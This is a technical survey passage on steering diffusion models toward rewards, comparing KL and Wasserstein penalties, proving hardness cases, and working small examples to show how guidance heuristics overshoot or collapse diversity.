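### Log-concavity near the answer

The distribution of all images is surely not log-concave, but the part of it near a particular image might be. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, by Xun, Gupta and Price, uses this idea to prove a guarantee that also allows for errors in the learned scores.

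Score errors are a problem even if p is a simple Gaussian. Suppose p is N(0, 1), a device reads x with noise variance 0.01, and Langevin dynamics starts from a fresh sample of p. Averaged over readings, the state has variance 1 at the start and end, but about 0.505 partway through, when it is roughly an average of two unrelated samples. With 1,000 such coordinates, the squared length of the state drops from about 1,000 to about 505. Samples from p are that short less than once in 10⁴⁰ draws, so the score errors there can be large even if the average error under p is small. Plain Langevin dynamics therefore needs large score errors to be exponentially rare.

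Xun, Gupta and Price avoid this detour by annealing, or moving the target gradually. They add decreasing amounts of extra noise to the reading y, which gives a sequence y₁, y₂, …, y_N = y that runs from almost uninformative to the real reading. The algorithm starts with an ordinary sample from the diffusion model, which is nearly correct for y₁. It then runs Langevin dynamics briefly toward the posterior for y₂, then y₃, and so on up to y. Neighbouring posteriors are similar enough that each run can be short, so the sample doesn't stray far from the training data.

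If p is strongly log-concave, then after a polynomial number of steps the output is, on average over readings, within total variation distance ε of the posterior. The proof only requires the average fourth power of the score error to be small. This condition is stronger than the squared-error condition for unsteered sampling but much weaker than requiring errors to be exponentially rare.

The local version of the theorem also requires a rough estimate x₀ of the true output, with Gaussian error of known size. Around most outputs of p, the log density must be nearly concave in a ball whose radius exceeds that error by a polynomial factor. The algorithm then samples from p given both y and x₀, again with error measured in total variation. The added estimate makes the one-way-function example easy.

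How accurate the estimate x₀ must be depends on the geometry of p. In the paper's example, p is uniform on a circle of radius 1, blurred by Gaussian noise of width w. Near the centre, the log density curves upward by an amount of order 1/w⁴, or about 160,000 for w = 0.05, but close to the circle it is nearly concave. The theorem applies if the error of x₀ is at most a small fraction of w, which is a strict requirement because w is roughly the thickness of the ring.

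A corollary covers reconstruction accuracy instead of sampling. Suppose some method, however slow, recovers x from y to within distance r with high probability, and a fast but crude method gets within R. If p is usually log-concave in a ball polynomially larger than R, then Xun, Gupta and Price's algorithm recovers x to within 2r in polynomial time. The factor of 2 appears because, given y, the true x and an independent posterior sample have the same distribution. The slow method's answer is usually within r of x, so it is also usually within r of the sample, and x and the sample are therefore usually within 2r of each other.

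None of these assumptions is easy to verify for an image model. Differentiating the score network gives the curvature near sample images, but a ball in 196,608 dimensions contains too many points to check. The score error is also hard to measure, because the training loss equals the squared error plus an unknown constant.

The paper's tests on face photographs start from diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a popular heuristic that replaces the value function with the reward of the average clean output. Spending more time on annealed Langevin steps brought the restorations closer to the originals but worsened the FID, a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones. For missing pixels, small enough steps beat DPS on both measures. The tests do not show whether the faces satisfy local log-concavity.

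### A weaker notion of closeness

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*, by Parulekar and colleagues, assumes exact scores, a smooth and concave reward, a base whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, and a base score that changes at a limited rate. It does not need log-concavity or an initial estimate. Bounded pixel values guarantee the tail condition, but the limit on the score's rate of change is more doubtful for images that lie near a thin surface.

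The algorithm adds noise to the base but leaves the reward unchanged. The resulting distribution, proportional to p_σ(x)·exp(r(x)), has score s_σ(x) + ∇r(x), which is easy to compute. It differs from the noised target π_σ, whose score involves the value function. At σ = 1 the base is a standard Gaussian, and multiplying it by exp(r) with a concave r keeps it strongly log-concave, so Langevin dynamics samples it quickly. The algorithm then slowly lowers σ while taking Langevin steps toward the current distribution.

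The paper states two guarantees for the output distribution q, which hold together if the algorithm stops slightly before σ = 0:

- q is close in KL divergence, and hence in total variation, to the target for a slightly noised base.
- q is close to the true target π in Fisher divergence, the average of ‖∇ log q − ∇ log π‖² over outputs of q.

There is no total variation or Wasserstein guarantee for the true target. The Fisher bound is proportional to κ^(−3/32), where κ is the factor by which the algorithm slows the noise schedule, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a schedule about 5 × 10¹⁰ times slower.

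A small Fisher divergence means q is roughly right within each cluster, but the weights of the clusters may be badly wrong. Parulekar and colleagues show this with two clusters. In a numerical version of their example, p is an equal mixture of two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (0, 0) and (100, 100), each with variance 1. A device measures the second coordinate with noise variance 999 and reads 0, so the second cluster should have probability about 0.7%. A sampler that gives it 50% is off by 49 percentage points in total variation, yet its Fisher divergence from the target is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The divergence is this small because the gradient of the log density depends on the weights only in the gap between the clusters, where outputs almost never land.

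Parulekar and colleagues argue that the first guarantee corrects the weights, since slight noise in the base hardly changes the 0.7%. But their algorithm would not succeed on this example in any realistic time. When the noise has fallen enough for the centres to be 14 apart, the second cluster's correct share is still about 49%. By the time the correct share has dropped to 40%, the centres are about 40 apart, and a Langevin sampler would need more than 10⁸⁰ units of time to cross between them. Almost half of the final outputs therefore come from the wrong cluster.

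The first guarantee therefore cannot hold in time polynomial in every parameter, including the distance between clusters. The hardness results support this conclusion. In Bruna and Han's smoothed cube, a little extra noise only slightly widens the clouds around the corners, and sampling stays as hard as before. An efficient algorithm that met the first guarantee for any polynomially small amount of noise would imply NP ⊆ BPP. The Fisher guarantee is better supported, since earlier work proved a similar result for plain Langevin dynamics.

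A sampler that met both guarantees could still miss fine details. In the one-way-function example, enough noise in the base erases the encoded bits of f(s), so the target for the noised base spreads over all inputs s. Parulekar and colleagues note that samples from this target need not contain a valid inverse.

### Improving a single output

Karan, Shah and Chen (2025), in *ReGuidance*, give up on sampling from the target. They take one candidate output, produced by any method, and try to raise both its reward and its realism, meaning its likelihood under p. Their method uses the deterministic form of the diffusion sampler, which adds no fresh noise, so each starting noise pattern leads to exactly one output. It has two steps:

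1. Run the unsteered deterministic sampler backwards from the candidate to find the noise pattern that would generate it.
2. Run a deterministic version of DPS from that noise pattern.

Karan and colleagues prove that this works for two kinds of Gaussian mixture. The output moves close to the set of points with the highest reward, and a candidate already in that set still moves closer to one of the mixture's peaks. They describe this as the first rigorous guarantee for DPS, which provably fails to sample from the tilted distribution even when p is a standard Gaussian.

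The guarantee does not cover how often each peak should appear over repeated runs. If a damaged photograph is consistent with two quite different scenes, a sampler that always returns the same one would satisfy the guarantee. That may be fine for someone who wants one plausible picture, but not for a doctor who needs to know what else a scan could show.

The proofs' Gaussian mixture assumption fails for any image model because real images are not distributed that way. But the weaker goal is easier to test, because researchers can compute the reward of a finished output directly and judge its realism at least roughly, while they usually don't know the correct weights of an image model's clusters.

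### Guarantees that assume a good value function

Other proofs return to the exact steering rule and ask how errors in an estimated value function affect the output. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, by Liang and Yu (October 2026), does this for users who care about the worst outputs as well as the average. Liang and Yu replace the average reward in the alignment objective with

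(1−θ)·(average reward) + θ·(average reward of the worst 1−β share of outputs),

where θ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of risk aversion. With β = 0.8, the second average covers the worst fifth.

This objective reduces to ordinary KL steering. For a fixed threshold c, one replaces r with the adjusted reward

(1−θ)·r + θ·( c − max(c − r, 0)/(1−β) ),

and a one-dimensional search finds the best c. With θ = 1 and β = 0.8, the adjusted reward is flat above c and falls five times as fast as r below it. The sampler therefore works hard to avoid bad outputs but gains nothing from making good ones better.

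The guarantee bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's output and its target, which the paper defines with a small correction to the threshold search. With the penalty weight λ restored, T denoising steps and a root-mean-square error ε in the value estimates, the main term is

√T · ε · e^B / (2λ), where B = (range of r)/λ · (1 − θ + θ/(1−β)).

A second, usually much smaller term accounts for error in the threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ = 0.1 and T = 100, then B is 10 for ordinary steering (θ = 0), and a total variation bound of 0.1 requires ε below 10⁻⁷. With the same rewards, λ and T, but θ = 1 and β = 0.8, B is 50 and the same bound requires ε below 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

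The exponential factor appears because ε is an average over outputs of the base model, while the target can make some outputs up to e^B times more likely. Rejection sampling from the base model has the same factor in the worst case, with about e^B draws per accepted output (22,000 for B = 10), and it needs no value function. So when B is small enough for the theorem to be useful, rejection sampling is practical too. On the MAX-CUT reward, B is at least d + 100, so the theorem does not conflict with the hardness proof.

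The theorem also assumes that the exponentiated value function is an exact weighted sum of a fixed list of known features at every noise level, and that the sampler can draw exactly from each reweighted denoising step. The first assumption is hard to check at high noise, where it matters most, because simulation gives poor estimates of the value function there.

In their experiments, Liang and Yu used neural networks as value functions and chose among a finite number of candidates at each step. They steered the image model Stable Diffusion v1.5 toward pictures of cats that compress to small files. The average reward rose from −96 without steering to −73 with ordinary steering and −67 with the risk-averse version. For the worst fifth of images, the figures were −123, −90 and −78. With an aesthetic score as the reward, the two steered versions were nearly equal. The risk-averse objective does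 not guarantee a better average. The gain may have occurred because the steeper adjusted reward amounts to stronger steering at the same λ.

*Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correction by simulation instead of learning it. The target is the base distribution conditioned on an event, such as the reward exceeding a threshold. The value function is then log h(x), where h(x) is the probability that generation from the noisy state x ends in the event. Tilted distributions with bounded rewards also fit this form if each finished output is randomly accepted with probability proportional to exp(r/λ) and the event is acceptance.

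At each step, the algorithm finishes the generation K times from the current state. It uses the first steps of the successful runs to estimate ∇ log h, which gives the direction to push the state. This doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the method also works when the reward comes from a black-box program.

The difficulty now is that ρ, the probability of the event under the base model, may be small. One term in the total variation bound is the base model's distance from the true data distribution, divided by ρ. Another term, for simulation error, shrinks roughly like K^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many runs. The algorithm also keeps its estimate of h at or above K^(−1/6) to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. Near pure noise the true h is about ρ, so this floor distorts the correction unless K exceeds ρ⁻⁶. For an event with probability 1%, that means 10¹²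 simulated runs at every step, whereas drawing from the base model until the event occurs takes about 100 tries.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues replace the simulated runs with a one-step prediction of the finished image. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, this raised the average aesthetic score from 6.37 to 6.73 and the time per image from 1.3 to 1.7 seconds. Full simulation reached 6.71 but took 40 seconds. The theorem does not cover the faster version, and we cannot conclude from similar average scores that either version samples from the intended target.

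## Proofs for the Wasserstein penalty: moving samples instead of reweighting them

In a May 2026 paper, Moitra and colleagues also study the squared Wasserstein distance as the penalty, D = W₂². With this penalty, steering moves each base sample to a nearby output with a higher reward, so it doesn't need the value function or the normalizing constant. It still has to find the best nearby output, and the difficulty of doing so depends on the reward, λ and which outputs the sampler may produce.

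The units of the weight λ also depend on the penalty. Under KL, λ has the same units as the reward, but under the Wasserstein penalty it is measured in reward per unit of squared distance. The same value can therefore mean weak steering under one penalty and strong steering under the other.

### One maximization per sample

Call the set of outputs that the steered sampler may produce the domain. It contains every output of p but can be larger. For images it might be all arrays of pixel values between 0 and 1, including arrays that look like nothing. The proximal map sends a sample y to

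T(y) = the x in the domain that maximizes r(x) − λ‖x − y‖².

Moitra and colleagues prove that if y is a random sample from p, then T(y) follows the target distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. W₂²(q,p) is already a minimum over pairings of X from q with Y from p, so maximizing E_q[r] − λW₂²(q,p) over q is the same as maximizing E[r(X) − λ‖X − Y‖²] over all joint distributions of X and Y in which Y has distribution p.
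2. Every such joint distribution amounts to drawing y from p and then drawing x from some distribution K_y on the domain. Nothing fixes the overall distribution of X in advance, so we can choose K_y for each y without regard to the others.
3. For a given y, the average of r(x) − λ‖x − y‖² over K_y is at most the maximum over x. Putting all of K_y's probability on T(y) attains this maximum.

Under a KL penalty the problem does not split up this way, because each output's probability depends on the normalizing constant, which involves all the other outputs.

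If several points tie for the maximum, several distributions are optimal, unlike under KL.

The splitting is older than diffusion models. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses it to make classifiers robust. Here p is the training data and r is the classifier's loss, so the map makes the most harmful small change to each training example.

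In practice a solver only approximates T. If its answer is within distance α of T(y) for every y, the output distribution is within W₂ distance α of the target.

### Concave rewards

If the reward is concave and the domain is convex, r(x) − λ‖x − y‖² is concave in x and has a single peak. Standard convex optimization methods find it efficiently, given the reward's values and gradients and a way to project points back onto the domain.

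For a quadratic reward there may even be a formula. Take the PARTITION reward r(x) = −(d+5)(w·x)² from the hardness proofs, with the solid ball of radius √d as the domain. This ball just contains the corners of the cube {−1, +1}^d. Setting the gradient to zero gives

T(y) = y − c·w, with c = (d+5)(w·y) / (λ + (d+5)‖w‖²).

With w = (3, 1, 1, 1), λ = 1/4 and the base sample y = (1, 1, 1, −1), the output is about (0.002, 0.667, 0.667, −1.333). This reduces w·x from 4 at y to 0.009 at the output. The calculation stays easy even when the integers in w have hundreds of digits, so the result for the concave case doesn't require the entries of w to be small. With a KL penalty, steering toward these rewards from the same base distribution is hard.

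Errors in the base model also have less effect under the Wasserstein penalty. For a concave reward, the proximal map never moves two samples further apart. So if the base sampler has W₂ error ε and the solver has error α, the steered output is within ε + α of the target. This bound also covers errors in the learned scores, because the network runs only in its ordinary, unsteered mode, where the 2022 sampling guarantee applies. The linear-tilt sampler, by contrast, has to query the network far outside its training range.

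### Rewards that depend on few directions

The second tractable class needs no concavity. Suppose r(x) = f(Bx), where B is a k × d matrix and f is L-Lipschitz, and let the domain be a ball of radius R. Write u for the part of x that affects the reward, which has at most k coordinates. The other coordinates only add to the distance from y, so the best choice is to leave them as they were. Moitra and colleagues turn this into a search:

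1. Draw y from the base model.
2. Lay a fine grid over all possible values of u.
3. At each grid point, combine u with y's other coordinates, shrinking those only if the result would otherwise leave the ball.
4. Compute the reward minus λ times the squared distance from y, and return the best point.

The search uses values of f but not its gradients, so f can be a black-box program. The grid has at most (1 + 2R/h)^k points, where h is the spacing that the proof requires. For fixed k, the running time is polynomial in d, R, L, ‖B‖, λ and 1/ε.

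As with the KL algorithms, the constants make the bound discouragingly large. With L = ‖B‖ = λ = 1, R = 5 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the spacing h is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound is up to 36 million points for one direction and 10¹⁵ for two. Samples near the edge of the ball require this fine spacing because a small change in u there can force a larger change in the other coordinates. Well inside the ball, a spacing of about 0.0008 is enough.

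The search also needs to cover only a neighbourhood of y. Moving a distance t raises the reward by at most L‖B‖t and adds a penalty of λt², so the best point is within L‖B‖/λ of y, which is 1 in this example. About 2,500 grid points are then enough for one direction and 6 million for two. Because every sample needs its own search, this is feasible when the reward is quick to compute but not when it is a large neural network.

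The theorem guarantees that the objective is within ε of its best possible value, but the output distribution can still be far from the target if the reward isn't concave. Suppose the reward is |x| in one dimension, λ = 1/2 and y = −0.01. The best output is −1.01, with an objective of 0.51. The point 0.99 has an objective of 0.49, so a search with tolerance 0.1 may return it, even though it is 2 away from the best output. If the reward is concave, any point whose objective is within ε of the maximum lies within √(ε/λ) of T(y).

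### Convex quadratics on a box

High-rank convex rewards are hard under the Wasserstein penalty as well, and the proof again uses MAX-CUT. Given a graph with d vertices, let the domain be the solid box [−1, 1]^d and let the base distribution always output 0. The reward is

r(x) = Σ (x_u − x_v)² + ‖x‖²,

where the sum runs over all edges (u, v). It is strictly convex in each coordinate when the others are fixed, so its maximum over the box lies at a corner. At a corner, ‖x‖² equals d and each edge adds 4 if its ends have different signs and 0 otherwise. The best corners are therefore exactly the maximum cuts.

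Moitra and colleagues state this result for a constraint, W₂(q,p) ≤ √d, instead of a penalty. Every point of the box is within √d of 0, so the constraint excludes nothing and the target puts all its probability on reward maximizers. As in the KL proofs, rounding a sampler's output to signs gives a maximum cut with high probability, so the problem is hard.

The penalized version is just as hard for λ < 1, although the paper doesn't say so. With y = 0, the penalty is λ‖x‖², which only lowers the coefficient of ‖x‖² in the objective from 1 to 1 − λ. The objective is still convex in each coordinate, and the same corners maximize it.

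This proof is less informative about steering than the KL reductions. The base distribution is a single point and the constraint has no effect, so the only difficulty is maximizing the reward over the box, which would be just as hard without a base model. The KL target for this base is trivial, because p only produces 0 and so does every reweighting of p. In the KL version of the MAX-CUT proof, the base had to spread its probability over all 2^d corners to make the problem hard. In both proofs the hard part is finding the best output, but the search covers only the outputs of p under KL and the whole domain under the Wasserstein penalty.

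Tractability also depends on the shape of the domain. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) shows how to maximize any quadratic function over a ball, including convex ones, to within a tolerance of ε. The running time is roughly N/√ε, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the matrix. If the reward is xᵀAx + b·x, the proximal objective is also quadratic, with matrix A − λI. On a ball, it can therefore be nearly maximized efficiently for convex quadratic rewards of any rank. The MAX-CUT proof depends on the corners of a box, which is the domain when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

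### Strong penalties make smooth rewards easy

A larger λ can also make the problem tractable, though Moitra and colleagues do not discuss this. Along any straight line, the penalty term −λ‖x − y‖² has second derivative −2λ. If the reward's second derivative never exceeds 2λ in any direction, the sum of the reward and the penalty term is concave, so convex optimization finds T(y) on a convex domain. For r(x) = xᵀAx, the condition is that λ is at least the largest eigenvalue of A. Sinha and colleagues base their training method on the same observation.

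When the graph in the MAX-CUT example is a square, the matrix of the reward has eigenvalues 1, 3, 3 and 5, so the problem is concave for λ ≥ 5. When λ is above 5, the map leaves the base sample at 0, which is easy to compute but doesn't increase the reward. When λ is below 5, the map sends 0 to one of the two hypercube corners that represent cutting every edge.

Samples can still move under a strong penalty. In the earlier example of 100 coins, each written as −1 or +1, the reward is 0.0075 S², where S is the sum of the coins. The largest eigenvalue is 0.75, so λ = 1 is in the easy range. Suppose the domain is the solid box [−1, 1]^100 and the base model has produced 60 heads. The map keeps the heads at 1 and moves each tail from −1 to about −0.79. Under KL with λ = 1, every coin would still be −1 or +1, usually with about 93 heads or 93 tails.

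For a learned reward, whether the condition holds depends on the network. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their slope can jump upward, and when it does, no finite λ is large enough. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such a network is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth networks instead. For a smooth classifier of handwritten digits, they found the problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they trained with a weaker penalty, the condition failed for more than 10%. So a real network can have an easy range of λ, but this classifier was small and trained to be robust, and large reward models may behave much worse.

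### PARTITION again, without the space between the corners

The concave case is easy because the output can leave the corners of the cube. The output (0.002, 0.667, 0.667, −1.333) nearly satisfies w·x = 0, but it does not split the integers into two groups because its entries are not ±1. Replacing each entry with its sign gives (1, 1, 1, −1), the vector we started from.

Suppose instead that the domain consists only of the sign vectors {−1, +1}^d. The proximal theorem still holds, since its proof never uses convexity. Let λ = 1/4 and keep the reward −(d+5)(w·x)². The following argument, which is not in the paper either, shows that the problem is hard again:

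1. Two sign vectors that differ in j places have squared distance 4j, so the penalty is j, which is at most d.
2. A solution of PARTITION has reward 0, so its objective is at least −d.
3. As in the KL proof, the reward at any other sign vector is at most −(d+5), and so is the objective.

If a solution exists, the map therefore sends every base sample to a nearest solution. The sample (1, 1, 1, −1) is two sign changes away from both solutions, (1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1), so either is a correct answer. Steering on this domain thus solves PARTITION, with the same caveat about extremely large integers as before.

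In Moitra and colleagues' analysis, concave rewards are hard under KL and easy under Wasserstein partly because the Wasserstein penalty permits outputs that p cannot produce. If both methods are restricted to outputs that p can produce, this reward is hard under both penalties.

### What this means for images

The difference is clearest in the restoration of a damaged photograph. The posterior-sampling reward −‖Mx − m‖²/(2σ_y²), where m now holds the measured values of the visible pixels, is concave, so the Wasserstein problem is easy. With σ_y = 0.1 and λ = 1, the map sets each visible pixel to 0.98 times its measured value plus 0.02 times its value in the random base sample, and leaves the missing pixels unchanged from that sample. The result is the damaged photograph with a piece of an unrelated picture in the hole. No choice of λ fixes this, because the reward does not depend on the missing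 pixels and the penalty discourages changing them. KL steering handles the same reward correctly because p relates the missing pixels to the visible ones. This relationship also makes posterior sampling hard.

*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) describes a similar failure when the reward is the average brightness of a handwritten digit. The reward's gradient is the same for every pixel, so the proximal map turns the black background gray instead of producing a brighter digit. With λ = 0.0064, the map raises every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by about 0.1, capping values at 1.

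Euclidean distance does not measure realism. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers between 0 and 1. Repainting a patch of 13 × 13 pixels from black to white changes the image by a squared distance of 507. Adding grain of size 0.05 to the whole image changes it by about 490, so the penalty for the two changes is almost the same.

A learned reward can make this worse. Suppose that near some image the reward is linear with a slope of ±0.001 in each number. With λ = 0.05, the map changes every number by only 0.01, which a viewer would hardly notice, but the predicted reward rises by almost 2. Sinha and colleagues use the same computation to fool classifiers with imperceptible changes, so the gain may have nothing to do with what the reward is supposed to measure. Robust training may be a partial remedy. In their results, the smallest change that flipped a robustly trained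 classifier's answer tended to make the digit look like the new class to a person, so a reward model trained this way might give more meaningful proximal steps.

A KL target, by comparison, stays within the support of p. It also keeps rare flaws fairly rare, because the tilt multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most exp(range of r/λ). If one base sample in a million is badly distorted and the range of the reward is 5λ, at most about 1 in 6,700 steered samples will be badly distorted. The Wasserstein penalty instead limits how far each sample moves, to at most √(range of r/λ), but this doesn't ensure that the moved sample is realistic.

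The KL penalty has a different weakness, which Beyler and Bach also point out. It ignores distance within the support, so it can let probability shift from one kind of image to a very different one.

Restricting the domain to realistic images could repair the Wasserstein target. But that domain is not convex, since the average of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure, and the PARTITION argument shows that concave rewards can be hard on a non-convex domain. Another option is to change the distance. In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) train models with a transport cost built from the pretrained model's own dynamics and extend the per-sample theorem to that cost.

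### The two penalties side by side

The table compares the proofs for four types of reward. The KL column assumes exact scores and bounded outputs.

| Reward | KL penalty (reweighting) | Wasserstein penalty (moving) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Easy for every base distribution and every strength of tilt. | Easy on a convex domain. Without boundaries, every sample shifts by b/(2λ). |
| Convex, depends on k directions | Easy for fixed k if the reward's slope is moderate. The time grows exponentially with k. | Easy for fixed k on a ball, even without convexity. The guarantee covers the objective's value, not closeness to the target. |
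| Concave quadratic of rank one | Hard, but the proof needs exponentially large entries. The case of moderate entries is open. | Easy on a convex domain, even with very large entries. Hard again if outputs must be sign vectors, by a proof that also needs large entries. |
| Convex quadratic of high rank | Hard, even with entries of moderate size. | Hard on a box when λ is small. Easy on a convex domain if the curvature is at most 2λ. On a ball, easy to nearly maximize for any λ. |

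## Small examples with a known answer: what guidance and each penalty actually produce

Most people who steer diffusion models use fast approximations with no proof of accuracy. For a large image model, nobody can compute the correct target, so it is hard to tell how far a method's output is from it. If the base distribution consists of two points or a few Gaussian clusters, the target has a formula, so we can check the output against it.

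### The reward of the predicted output

The simplest approximation is gradient guidance, which replaces the value function with r(x̂)/λ, where x̂ is the average clean output given the current noisy state. The network already predicts x̂, so each step needs the reward and its gradient at only one point. DPS, the restoration heuristic from earlier, uses this approximation.

In this example, the base distribution has two points, {−1, +1}, the reward is r(x) = 2x, and λ = 1. Because the reward is linear, the exact shifted-score rule applies and guidance is unnecessary, but the example shows how guidance goes wrong. If q is the probability that the current noisy state would end at +1 without steering, the true value function is log(q·e² + (1−q)·e⁻²). Guidance instead applies the reward to the predicted output, 2q − 1, which gives 4q − 2. The two functions agree at q = 0 and q = 1, but the sampler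 uses their slopes, which differ.

The slopes also determine what comes out. During generation, q wanders randomly until it reaches 0 or 1. If the sampler adds fresh noise in very small steps and uses a function G(q) as its value function, a standard formula for one-dimensional diffusions gives

P(output is +1) = ∫₀^{q₀} e^(−2G(q)) dq / ∫₀¹ e^(−2G(q)) dq,

where q₀ is the share of +1 in the base distribution. The true value function gives exactly the tilted distribution. Guidance gives (1 − e^(−8q₀))/(1 − e⁻⁸).

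| q | True slope | Guided slope | Correct share of +1 when q₀ = q | Guided share of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 4 | 85.8% | 55.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4 | 99.8% | 99.96% |

Guidance pushes too weakly when the good output is unlikely and too strongly when it is already likely. For a balanced base, the two errors happen to cancel, but not if the points are −2 and 2 and the reward is −0.15(x−2)². Guidance then produces the better point 95% of the time instead of the correct 92%. Guidance fails most when good outputs are rare, which is when steering would be most useful. With q₀ = 0.01 and the original reward, guidance produces the good output 8% of the time, while the correct share is 36%.

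Practitioners usually tune the strength of the guidance, as *GLASS Flows* (2025) recommends for its approximate version. In the two-point example, multiplying the guidance by 2.44 gives the correct 86% for q₀ = 0.1. But on a balanced base, the same multiplier makes −1 appear about once in 17,000 runs, when it should appear once in 56.

### Too far and too narrow

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, derive the error in closed form for Gaussian bases. Their approximation is slightly different: it finishes the generation k times from the current noisy state, averages exp(r/λ) over the results and follows the gradient of the average's logarithm. For a Gaussian base, the reward −‖x − a‖² and k = 1, this gives the same average push as gradient guidance.

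Consider a direction in which the base has variance V, and let s = V/λ. The exact tilt moves the mean toward a by a fraction 2s/(1+2s) of the distance and divides the variance by 1 + 2s. With a deterministic sampler, guidance moves the mean by the fraction

√(πs) · e^(−s) · erfi(√s), where erfi(z) = (2/√π)·∫₀^z e^(t²) dt,

and multiplies the variance by e^(−2s). For s above about 0.85, the mean overshoots a itself.

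Suppose the base is N(0, 1), the reward is −(x−3)² and λ = 1. The correct target has mean 2 and variance 0.33, but guidance produces mean 3.23 and variance 0.14. Guidance's average reward is −0.19, compared with −1.33 for the correct target, so anyone who looked only at the reward would prefer the wrong distribution. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking. The reward here is a plain quadratic and the scores are exact, so the cause cannot be a flawed learned reward model, which is often blamed for reward hacking.

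The type of sampler also matters. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the same guidance gives mean 2.59 and variance 0.25 in this example. The mean is still shifted too far and the variance is still too small, but both errors are smaller.

Using more completions helps very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the output with k completions stays within a distance of order √(log k) of the output with one. They propose a correction that needs less computation, which replaces λ during generation with λ + 2v, where v is the remaining variance of the clean output given the noisy state. This weakens the guidance early on, when the prediction is uncertain, and restores it to full strength at the end. The correction is exact for a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. For other models, v has no such simple formula, and they suggest tuning the assumed base variance.

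The correction doesn't help guidance put the right share of samples in each cluster. In the paper's example, the base is two equally likely Gaussian clusters on either side of 0, and the reward is 0 for positive outputs and −R for negative ones. The correct share of positive outputs is 1/(1 + e^(−R/λ)), but with any finite k, guidance leaves the share at one half because a step function has zero gradient almost everywhere. This requires a perfectly sharp step. With a steep but smooth ramp, a few completions land on the ramp and have large gradients, so the average push points toward the better cluster, though individual estimates are very noisy.

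Running the sampler n times and keeping the best output raises the share of positive outputs to 1 − 2^(−n). Dandapanthula and Boffi see this as the reason best-of-n helps so much in practice. But the share depends on n, not on λ. If R = λ, the target is 73% positive, while the best of eight runs is positive 99.6% of the time.

### Steering toward a class

When someone asks an image model for a class or prompt z, the reward is log p(z|x), the log probability that image x belongs to z. Users usually steer more strongly than λ = 1, and papers write 1/λ = 1 + w, so the intended target is proportional to p(x)·p(z|x)^(1+w).

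Classifier guidance and its classifier-free variant add (1+w) times the gradient of log p(z|noisy x) to the base score. This averages the class probability over the possible clean outputs and then raises the average to the power 1 + w, whereas the exact value function raises each probability to that power before averaging.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, study two classes that occupy separate intervals, [α₁, α₂] and [−α₂, −α₁]. Every point in the right-hand interval has probability 1 of belonging to the positive class, and raising 1 to a power changes nothing. The target is therefore the ordinary distribution of that class for every w. If q is the chance that a noisy state ends in the positive class, the true value function is log q, but guidance uses (1+w)·log q, so its push is 1 + w times as strong as it should be.

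As a result, samples pile up at the outer edge α₂, as far as possible from the other class:

1. The strong push carries the sample past the right-hand interval.
2. Once the class is practically certain, the extra push vanishes and ordinary denoising pulls the sample back.
3. The sample reaches α₂ so late that it has no time to spread into the interval.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for the deterministic sampler with exact scores. The conditions of their detailed theorem hold only for w above roughly 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, but their simulations with two unit squares show the same crowding at values people use. They judged w = 3 the best setting in those simulations. At larger values, the paths swung out and back, and some samples ended outside the square. Guidance has no effect on the output if each interval shrinks to a single point, so a two-point test would not have revealed the problem.

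Small score errors can ruin a guided sample because its path leaves the data. In their construction, both learned scores are wrong only far from the data, where the training distributions have almost no probability. The guided sample enters this region, where the incorrect terms cancel, and stays there until generation ends. For the intervals in their proof, [1, 2] and [−2, −1], the sample ends outside the data only if w exceeds about 6 × 10²⁷, so the construction shows how this failure can happen but gives no realistic threshold for w.

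Chidambaram and colleagues also analyze the overlapping mixture ½N(−1, 1) + ½N(1, 1). Here the intended tilt does move outward as w grows, but its peak moves only about as fast as ½·log w, while the guided samples move in proportion to √w. For w = 3, the tilt peaks at about 1.4, and a guided run that starts from noise value 0 ends at about 2.3. For w = 100, the tilt peaks at 2.5 and the same guided run ends at 10.

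However, guidance does not always overshoot. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that unconditional image models are much cruder than conditional ones. They therefore model the conditional distribution as a mixture of Gaussian clusters equidistant from a centre, and the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian at that centre. They then derive the exact density of the guided output at every guidance strength.

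In one of their examples, the conditional model is ½N(−3, 1) + ½N(3, 1) and the unconditional model is N(0, 1). With w = 2, the tilt that the two models imply is very nearly ½N(−9, 1) + ½N(9, 1). According to their formula, the right-hand cluster of guided samples has its median at 8.1, and 90% of the cluster lies between 5.7 and 10.1. The tilt's right-hand cluster has its median at 9, and 90% of it lies between 7.4 and 10.6. On average, guided samples fall short of the tilt, and they have a long tail toward the centre.

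Pfrommer and colleagues describe the guided density as the product of two effects. Guidance multiplies each cluster's variance and its distance from the centre by 1 + w. It also favours outputs near the one the sampler would generate from zero noise. The second effect reduces diversity, but they prove that it stays bounded no matter how strong the guidance is, so other kinds of output can still occur.

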